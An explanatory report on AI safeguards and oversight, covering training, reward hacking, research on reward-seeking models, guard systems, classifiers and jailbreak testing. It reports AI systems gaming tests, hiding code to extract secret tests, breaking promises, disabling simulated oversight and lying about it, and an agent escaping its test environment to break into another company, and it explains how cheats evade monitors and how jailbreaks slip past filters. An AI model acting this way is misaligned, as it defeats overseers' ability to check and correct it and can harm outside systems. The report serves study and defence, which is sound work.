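# AI safeguards and oversight: what is being built, and whether it justifies reassurance

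## What are the safeguards for, and what would justify reassurance?

AI safeguards are the measures that developers and governments use to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some are technical, such as training a system to refuse certain requests, putting a filter in front of it, or monitoring what it does. Others are rules and institutions that determine which protections a company must have, who checks them, and what happens when they fail. The worst harms are catastrophic, meaning mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Researchers, companies and governments are working on protections against all these harms. Is that a reason for everyone else to worry less?

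Many people were asking these questions in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that neither it nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Within days, two writers replied with reassurance about human extinction but not about AI's other dangers. The AI critic Gary Marcus told readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030, but he also listed many AI risks as real (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). The journalist Carl Franzen's headline is more reassuring than his argument, which is that he is less worried about AI wiping out humanity than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people (Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

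### Models, training and agents

A general-purpose AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. It consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the model, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

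The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence commissioned by governments, describes two main stages of training an AI model (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model, often by rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest. The resulting behaviour depends on learned numbers, called weights, rather than written rules, so even the developers often cannot explain why a model did something or predict where it will fail. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who gets a copy can run the model or retrain it until it stops refusing requests.

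An agent is a model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a command line, which the software around it provides. The model plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans the next. A bad step can take effect at once, while a chatbot's bad answer usually does nothing until a person acts on it.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few such companies.

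### Four routes to catastrophe

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes expertise that few people have, and a model could supply some of it by explaining procedures and working out why an experiment failed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It is uncertain how much this ability would help someone make a real weapon. An attacker still needs equipment, controlled materials and hands-on experience. Testing the question directly might break the law or a treaty, so researchers measure how much models help with harmless stand-in tasks. Earlier trials found that AI helped little or not at all beyond what internet access provided, but a later one, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their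 new models would help novices make such weapons, so they added protections as a precaution.

A cyberattack becomes a catastrophe when it disables systems on which many lives depend, such as a power grid. The need for skilled labour has limited such attacks, since someone must find a flaw in the target's software, write code to exploit it and keep access to the system long enough to do damage. Automation reduces that need. In a competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first, and nobody has established which side gains more.

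Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. It would require systems able to defeat oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The tendency can arise without malice. Researchers once trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is an example of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a capable system with access to important computers, misalignment could be hard to notice and harder to stop. Laboratory tests provide some evidence for this concern. Models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about doing so. Expert views range widely,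 from finding loss of control implausible to putting a substantial probability on human extinction.

The main danger of AI that speeds up AI research is that it could bring about the other three harms sooner. If AI systems do most of the designing and training of their successors, new generations could appear faster than people can test them, understand them or write rules for them. A safeguard that worked for one model would then be used on a much stronger one before anyone had checked that it still worked. People might formally remain in charge while approving work they could no longer follow.

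### Assurance and reassurance

A technical safeguard is built into or around the AI system. One example is a classifier, a second model that checks what users type, or what the main model writes, and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. An oversight framework applies to the people and companies instead. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after a preview for "trusted partners". The US government had requested this restriction to allow time to assess the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety). The request concerned who could use the model and when, rather than how it worked.

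Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, based on evidence that others can examine. For example, a nuclear plant operator offers assurance by showing an inspector that the plant's risk stays within a stated numerical limit. Bengio and colleagues observe that frontier AI developers' safety policies typically contain no such limit.

Reassurance is a message meant to reduce worry, whether or not evidence supports it. It may be correct, but a listener cannot tell from the message alone, even when the message is official. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI in August 2026 and decided not to release it publicly. The framework may be excellent, but outsiders cannot check, so the announcement offers them only reassurance.

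### Five claims that sound alike

Someone who says that the problem is in hand may mean any of these:

1. Work is under way.
2. Measures exist.
3. The measures work.
4. Present risk is low.
5. Risk will stay low.

People can easily hear a claim near the top of the list and come away believing one near the bottom. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had a measure in place, the test environment, and people had worked on it, but it did not contain the agent.

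Low present risk does not show that safeguards work. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, mainly because the systems were not capable enough. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. These limits are a real reason for calm, but they have little to do with safeguards, and the reassurance holds only while the limits remain.

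A forecast that risk will stay low needs more evidence than a claim that risk is low now. Bengio and colleagues report that agents could reliably complete software tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also cite a trend in which the length of task agents can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it grows more than threefold in one year and more than tenfold in two, so a statement about present risk needs a date. To establish that risk will stay low, someone would have to argue that protections will improve as fast as capabilities, that progress will stall, or that somebody will hold capabilities back until protections catch up.

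The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Without that guarantee, nobody is entitled to present continued low risk as a scientific finding, though few technologies come with one and its absence does not make catastrophe likely.

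### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so its conclusions and the UN panel's are not entirely independent, but the report has an unusually broad base. World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, mandated a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI, and the February 2026 report is the second edition. More than 100 experts contributed. Its advisory panel has representatives from the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, where the best-known frontier developers are based. The advisory panel gave technical feedback and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but the independent writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations.

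They conclude overall that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient". It has become harder for attackers to get harmful outputs from models, but users can still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Twelve companies published or updated safety policies in 2025, but there is little evidence yet on how well those policies work. Of the five claims, this evidence strongly supports the claims that work is under way and that measures exist, and partly supports the claim that the measures work. They say it is unclear whether today's safeguards will be enough for more capable systems.

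The report's findings about what AI can do have not lasted. The writers used evidence published before December 2025, and events have since overtaken several of their limits:

| Finding in February 2026 | What happened later in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems lack the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption | In December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies |
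| Nobody has reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world | In July an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face |
| AI cannot solve mathematics problems that require novel insight | By July AI had helped to settle a long-standing open problem |

*AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the cryptography announcement followed a US government statement that AI companies' discoveries affected the security of some systems in current use. All three corrections point in the same direction. Where the February report is reassuring because AI could not yet do something, that reassurance is probably out of date. Better safeguards could answer the report's doubts about them, but stronger models make those doubts more pressing.

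### Three tests for a safeguard

To justify confidence, a safeguard must first cover the route to harm. A filter on a company's chatbot may block questions about pathogens but do nothing to restrict specialised biological design software. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 such tools. Company policies have similar gaps. Of the twelve that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, six name AI research by AI systems among the risks they cover, and the other six offer nothing to assess on that risk.

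Reassurance also depends on whether the measure works under pressure. A filter should be judged by how well it stops people who are determined to get round it, since stopping curious users is easy. Pressure can also come from the model. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, which is one source of the "evaluation gap" between test results and behaviour in real use. The market can add pressure too, when a rival is about to release something and a safeguard is slow or expensive. A measure that sometimes fails can still be worth having as one of several layers, provided someone has measured how often it fails and whether the other layers fail at the same time.

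The remaining test is whether anyone is obliged to act when the measure fails. Bengio and colleagues expect some failures to get through whatever developers do. They found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it law. An obligation specifies who must respond, what they must do and what happens to them if they don't. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 went ahead because the government asked and the company agreed. That was useful, but it doesn't show what the government could have done if the company had refused.

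## Can training or design make a model safe?

Training is the earliest safeguard, since it determines how a model behaves before any filter or monitor is applied. After pre-training alone, a model will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a weapon. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers most questions and refuses some. Developers also want the assistant to stay honest and careful in situations that training did not cover. This is harder, because they can only reward particular behaviour and hope that the model generalises from it as intended.

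### How developers shape behaviour

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a three-step recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and that developers still build on. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests, including refusals of dangerous ones, and the model learns to imitate them. This works much like pre-training, but with far less text of far higher quality.

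Writing example answers is slow, and people find judging them easier. So the developer has the model write several answers to the same request and asks people which they prefer. The developer then uses their choices to train a separate reward model, which scores any answer. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that a person would choose one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If one answer scores a point higher, that chance is 73%.

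Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the model. The model answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats many times without a person checking each answer, because the score is used in place of human judgement. Developers can also replace the human judges with another AI model. That is cheaper and faster, but the model being trained may learn the AI judge's mistakes.

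For some tasks, a computer can check the result directly, for example by running a program's tests. Lambert describes reinforcement learning across roughly a million practice environments, with big runs occupying more than 10,000 chips for weeks, and says that on balance it now uses more computing power than pre-training. Much of a modern model's training therefore rewards it for finishing tasks.

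Developers also write down how they want a model to behave, in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. They can use this document at every step of the training recipe. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the written principles and rewrites it, and the rewritten version becomes a training example. A model can also compare two answers and pick the one that fits the document better, and these choices train the reward model. The document can also settle conflicts in advance. OpenAI's rules, for instance, rank the company's policies above users' requests.

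Outsiders can read a published rule and object to it, which they can't do with the scattered preferences of thousands of raters. But a constitution doesn't fix a model's character, because the model learns from examples and scores, which may teach something slightly different from the document's rules. Some evidence suggests that the choice of document matters. In a small study, *Character training side effects*, a model trained on a "loving" constitution held up better under varied instructions than the same model trained on a deliberately misaligned one. Instructions alone could produce a similar effect in that study, with somewhat stronger side effects.

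### When the reward misses the goal

A made-up example shows how training can go wrong. A developer trains a model to write working programs by giving it one point whenever a program passes a set of tests. When the model writes the program properly, it passes 60% of the time. The model can also cheat by finding the test questions and writing a program that just prints the expected answers, which always passes but is useless for anything else. At the start, the model cheats in 2% of its attempts. The example assumes that each round of training makes a method more or less common in proportion to the points it earned.

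Cheating earns 1 point on average and honest work earns 0.6, so every round multiplies the odds of cheating by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Average score | Programs that really work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| 8 | 55% | 82% | 27% |
| 16 | 99% | 99% | 1% |

A developer who watched only the score would be delighted. The algorithm worked correctly throughout, and the model learned to pass tests because the developer rewarded it for passing them.

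Researchers call this reward hacking, and it happens in frontier models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model hid code in its trial submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same set-up. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists the Hugging Face break-in among the real incidents that reward hacks have caused.

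A developer can add a monitor that detects cheating and takes away the points. In the example, suppose the monitor catches nine in ten crude cheats. Crude cheating then earns 0.1 on average, well below the 0.6 for honest work, so training eliminates it. But if there is also a disguised way to cheat that the monitor catches only two times in ten, it earns 0.8, and training makes it more common. Hu and colleagues describe this problem in real training and propose a way around it. When their monitor detects a hack, they confine what the model learns from it to a particular set of weights, which they delete after training. Deleting these weights can remove even hacks that the monitor missed, though so far they have shown this only with small models and simple monitors.

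### Models that aim at the grader

Copying out test answers works for only one kind of task. A model might instead learn a general strategy of working out what the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards and then doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this strategy reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards honest work, a reward-seeking model does honest work, and its behaviour looks exactly like that of a model that does what its developers intend. The difference appears when the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend. In one case that the researchers picked as an illustration, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the request indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4.

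Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, tested how a model responds to a grader's preferences by changing what it believed those preferences were. Simply telling the model what the grader likes is a poor test, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or realise that it is in an experiment. The researchers instead produced two sets of fake documents, thousands in all, including news articles, textbook passages and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set until it treated the contents as fact, then gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each style appeared.

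The reversal puts the grader and the users in open conflict, so the model has to side with one of them. If the documents had described only the grader's taste, the model might have concluded that users shared it, and a helpful model would have changed its style too. The researchers checked the method on models deliberately trained to please a known party. For a model trained to please graders, a style was 81 percentage points more common when the grader favoured it than when users did. The method also identified a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model rather than a fault in the measurement.

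They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a single reinforcement learning run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership, and against a fictional European law that served as a control. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

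Code style is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

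| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what the grader would reward in both columns, even when that meant being honest. It broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. Learning that graders reward honesty did change its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could get out of trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern, with a small difference early in the run and a large one late.

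This run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used, or any other product. They are evidence of what reinforcement learning can do to a model when nothing counteracts it. Safety training might remove the tendency. It might also only teach the model that graders currently want honesty, in which case the model would behave well for as long as it believed that. The two outcomes could look the same in an ordinary test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release in their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

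Not every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, published in December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning inevitably produces reward-seeking. How a developer trains a model seems to matter a lot. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. On one style of code, its average lean towards the grader was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary version. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5, another open model, gave 15 points against 2.

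### Does more varied training help?

When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers usually respond with more varied training. The agent that went to the coin's old spot could have learned to seek the coin itself if its trainers had moved it around, because that would have separated the coin from its location. It is harder to separate the intended goal from reward-seeking, because satisfying the grader is by definition what earns the reward in every training task.

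More varied training might even make matters worse. If 10,000 practice attempts all use the same task, a trick that suits that task can be rewarded 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, each task's own trick can be rewarded only ten times, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be rewarded in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

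Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. The researchers have checked the framework against real training runs, but the prediction about variety is theoretical and doesn't show how much reward-seeking a particular frontier model has. Honest problem-solving also works across many environments, so variety should favour it as well. Which of the two benefits more depends on which earns more reward, and that depends on how good the graders are. If the prediction holds, it is uncomfortable for developers, who want variety because it makes models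 more capable.

### How well alignment training works

There is good evidence that training can reduce bad behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations that put a model under pressure to be dishonest, overconfident or unwilling to accept correction. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning, then compared the model with one that had the same starting point and computing power but was trained without the conversations. The model trained with them did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and similar failures.

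The improvement also spread between subjects. A model that practised good behaviour only in conversations about health became less prone to deception and reward hacking elsewhere. When health and science were left out of the training, the model still improved on health. This is encouraging because nobody can write a training example for every situation. But earlier research found that bad behaviour can spread too, and that training a model to misbehave in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many.

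Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the effects of their training. Instructions to play a harmful character had less effect on the specially trained model than on the comparison model, although both still responded to instructions to be helpful. Further training on bad medical advice also did less damage to the specially trained model's behaviour in other areas, but the comparison model in that test had no reinforcement learning. As the team acknowledge, some of the resistance may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the special material.

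AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for ten kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass refusals. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the scores and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents.

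Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) covers only "well-characterized" failures, which is an important restriction. The agents could improve steadily because benchmarks for these failures already existed. The paper lists three for privacy, for example. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for whether a model would keep accepting correction once it was powerful enough to refuse. The study shows that developers can make quick progress on failures they know how to measure, but they don't know how to measure most of the failures behind fears about loss of control.

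All these results come from tests, and some models recognise when they are being tested. A reward-seeking model that learned "graders like honesty" could improve on dozens of honesty benchmarks at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results on resistance also come from tests, but they are somewhat harder to explain that way because the harmful instructions pushed the model towards behaviour that its earlier training had penalised. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to the same model before and after safety training would be more informative. If the model stayed honest even when it believed that graders reward lying, there would be much better reason to rely on its honesty.

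Developers can also add synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to a model's pre-training data, which is appealingly cheap. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that this cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI made behaviour worse. Post-training weakened both effects but did not erase them.

Removing bad training data is less dependable than adding good data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied odd behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived scenario. Much of this behaviour came from the older "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For certain small sets of requests, having a different teacher write the answers eliminated both behaviours, but deleting the examples did not.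 The researchers still don't know which features of the remaining data transmit the behaviour. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Safety training therefore does a lot of good but offers limited assurance. It makes the models people use every day more honest and harder to misuse, so a person worried about a chatbot's medical advice has some reason to be reassured. But it doesn't yet show why a model behaves well, which people would need to know before trusting the model in a situation unlike its training.

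### Systems meant to be safe by design

Some researchers would rather build a system that has no goals, so that none can turn out to be harmful. Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but be non-agentic, meaning that it would not pursue goals or take actions of its own. It would learn to estimate how likely statements are to be true, so its training should not reward flattery or deception, whereas training a chatbot on people's approval may teach it to say what they like to hear.

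Such a system could guard ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was above a limit. The estimate would account for several explanations of the situation, not just the most likely one. Suppose the guard assigns a 90% probability to an explanation in which a command is harmless, and 10% to one in which the command has a 5% chance of shutting down a hospital's computers. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, so a guard with a limit of 0.1% would block the command even though it is probably harmless.

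Bengio founded an organisation called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to develop the idea. By July 2026 LawZero had published a safety case for a non-agentic guard that would watch other companies' models and block dangerous actions, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the honest AI as something researchers were building. The next thing to look for is a guard that performs well against the strongest agents.

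Several hard problems remain. The guard must give good probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened, so it can't learn them from past cases. It must also be extremely accurate, because small risks add up. If it let through every action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and agents took a million actions a day, it could in principle allow nearly one disaster a day on average. An agent trained alongside the guard might learn to find actions that the guard misjudges, just as the model in the programming example learned to cheat in ways its monitor missed. It is also easy to turn the non-agentic system into an agent, by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a program carry out the answer.

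In mathematical verification, engineers write a precise description of the system and its surroundings, called a world model, and a precise statement of what must never happen, called a specification. They then look for a proof that the system can't violate the specification in the world as described, which would be a stronger guarantee than a low probability of failure. A small, reliable program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. This is attractive now that AI systems are good at mathematics, because people could rely on even a very long proof written by an untrusted model.

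The method already works for some software. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, and researchers have proved properties of small neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Those networks have a few hundred units each, while a frontier model has many billions of weights. Engineers could avoid verifying the model itself by putting a verified gate around it, so size may not be the worst difficulty.

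Specifying what the gate should prevent is harder. An engineer can specify that a medical pump must never deliver more than a certain dose in an hour, and can prove that its software keeps to that limit. Nobody knows how to specify in mathematics that an answer about chemistry must never help anyone make a weapon. Whether it helps depends on who reads the answer, what they already know and what equipment they have, and the world model would have to include all of this. If the world model leaves out a way to cause harm, that harm can still happen even when the proof is valid.

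Verification is therefore more promising for the systems around a model than for the model's judgement. A developer could try to prove that a test environment has no path to the open internet, or that an agent can't change its own permissions. Writing those specifications wouldn't require a definition of harm. A gap in that kind of environment let OpenAI's agent reach Hugging Face.

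## Can filters and access limits stop misuse?

Even a well-trained model sometimes answers a question it shouldn't, so developers add further checks. Some filter what people ask and what the model answers, and others limit access based on who is asking.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone wants a chatbot's help to make a virus more dangerous. Before they send a message, the company that runs it can turn away customers from countries it doesn't serve, reject stolen payment cards and look for signs that one person is running many accounts.

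An input classifier checks each incoming request and can block it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most strictly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that shapes Claude's character. When a new danger appears, staff can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

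If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, as it was trained to do. A model that refuses too readily can't help a nurse with a question about poisons, so developers try to reduce both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones.

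If the model does begin to answer, an output classifier can read the text and stop the response. Some classifiers check the question and answer together, since a harmless-looking paragraph may be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which deals with cyberattacks, also mentions activation classifiers. These examine the numbers inside the main model as it works, so they don't depend on wording alone.

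A company can have a weaker model answer risky requests instead of refusing them. Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic plans to offer scientists trusted access, lifting some of the restrictions once it has checked who they are and where they work.

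The last check comes after the conversation. Software searches stored conversations for patterns that no single message reveals, and staff investigate the most worrying cases. They can close accounts, warn other companies and inform the authorities. This check depends on stored conversations, and some customers use services that don't keep them.

### Why the filters arrived in 2025

Early in 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which novices planned weapons-related tasks, some with its newest model and some without. The model helped somewhat, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world, according to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*. That result was fairly reassuring, but the next models were better at biology, and the company could no longer rule out that they would give a novice meaningful help.

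In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, calling the decision precautionary. OpenAI did the same in July for an agent that could browse the web and run programs. OpenAI acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies preferred the risk of a needless filter, which would use computing power and frustrate some biologists, to the risk of a missing one, which could contribute to an epidemic.

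Those first filters were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The strongest models of 2026 raise a harder problem because they might also help trained scientists. In June Anthropic released one underlying model as both Fable 5, which is public but blocks high-risk biology and cyber tasks, and Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Anthropic (2026) gives the model's powerful capabilities as the reason. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, kept the same biological safeguards, and Anthropic expressed some uncertainty about how far it could help develop novel weapons. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers and later investigation to prevent cyber misuse.

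### What 95% detection means

Suppose a company uses a filter on 10 million conversations a day, ten of which are dangerous. The filter detects 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Conversations | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and flagged | 9.5 | about 3,500 |
| Dangerous and missed | 0.5 | about 180 |
| Harmless but flagged | about 10,000 | about 3.6 million |

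Only about one flagged conversation in a thousand is dangerous. The filter can block all flagged conversations automatically, but this would annoy 10,000 customers a day. Finding the dangerous people among them is harder. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each conversation, the company needs about 120 people reading for seven hours every day. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every two and a half working weeks and could easily miss it.

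Better classifiers leave reviewers with fewer flagged conversations to read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of real traffic. A false-alarm rate that low would halve the reviewers' work. The new version also needs only a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design, which makes a company more likely to check every conversation.

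A company can also have another AI model sort the flagged conversations first. If that model discards 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, people have only about 109 conversations a day to read, of which eight or nine are dangerous. Nobody then reads the roughly 350 dangerous conversations a year that the model discards. The filter has already blocked them, but the people responsible are free to try again. In practice, sorting can miss a much larger share of the real cases. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, discusses a second sorting stage that the company uses when monitoring its own staff's AI use. That stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also lost most of the real ones.

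Anthropic had to rely on this kind of sorting after a serious mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic had left its suppliers to vet the contractors, and it concluded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those suppliers.

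To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that the gap caused no disaster, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5's judgement, since people read only 92 transcripts. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. For eleven months, the contractors' filter would have missed any dangerous conversation, compared with one in twenty for the filter in the worked example.

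### How testers attack the filters

Someone planning a weapon needs more than one answer. If they need eight, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, their chance of getting all eight on the first attempt is about one in 26 billion. They could keep trying, but each blocked attempt would give the company another chance to notice them.

A universal jailbreak removes this advantage. It is a single method that gets past the safeguards on any question, so the eight chances are no longer independent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays outsiders who find one and report it privately, so the company can fix the weakness before many people know about it.

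In Anthropic's first test, its classifiers reduced the success rate of a large set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, the company invited the public to attack a demonstration version. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and the challenge produced one universal jailbreak. The newer version of the classifiers did better. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody got the model it protected to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

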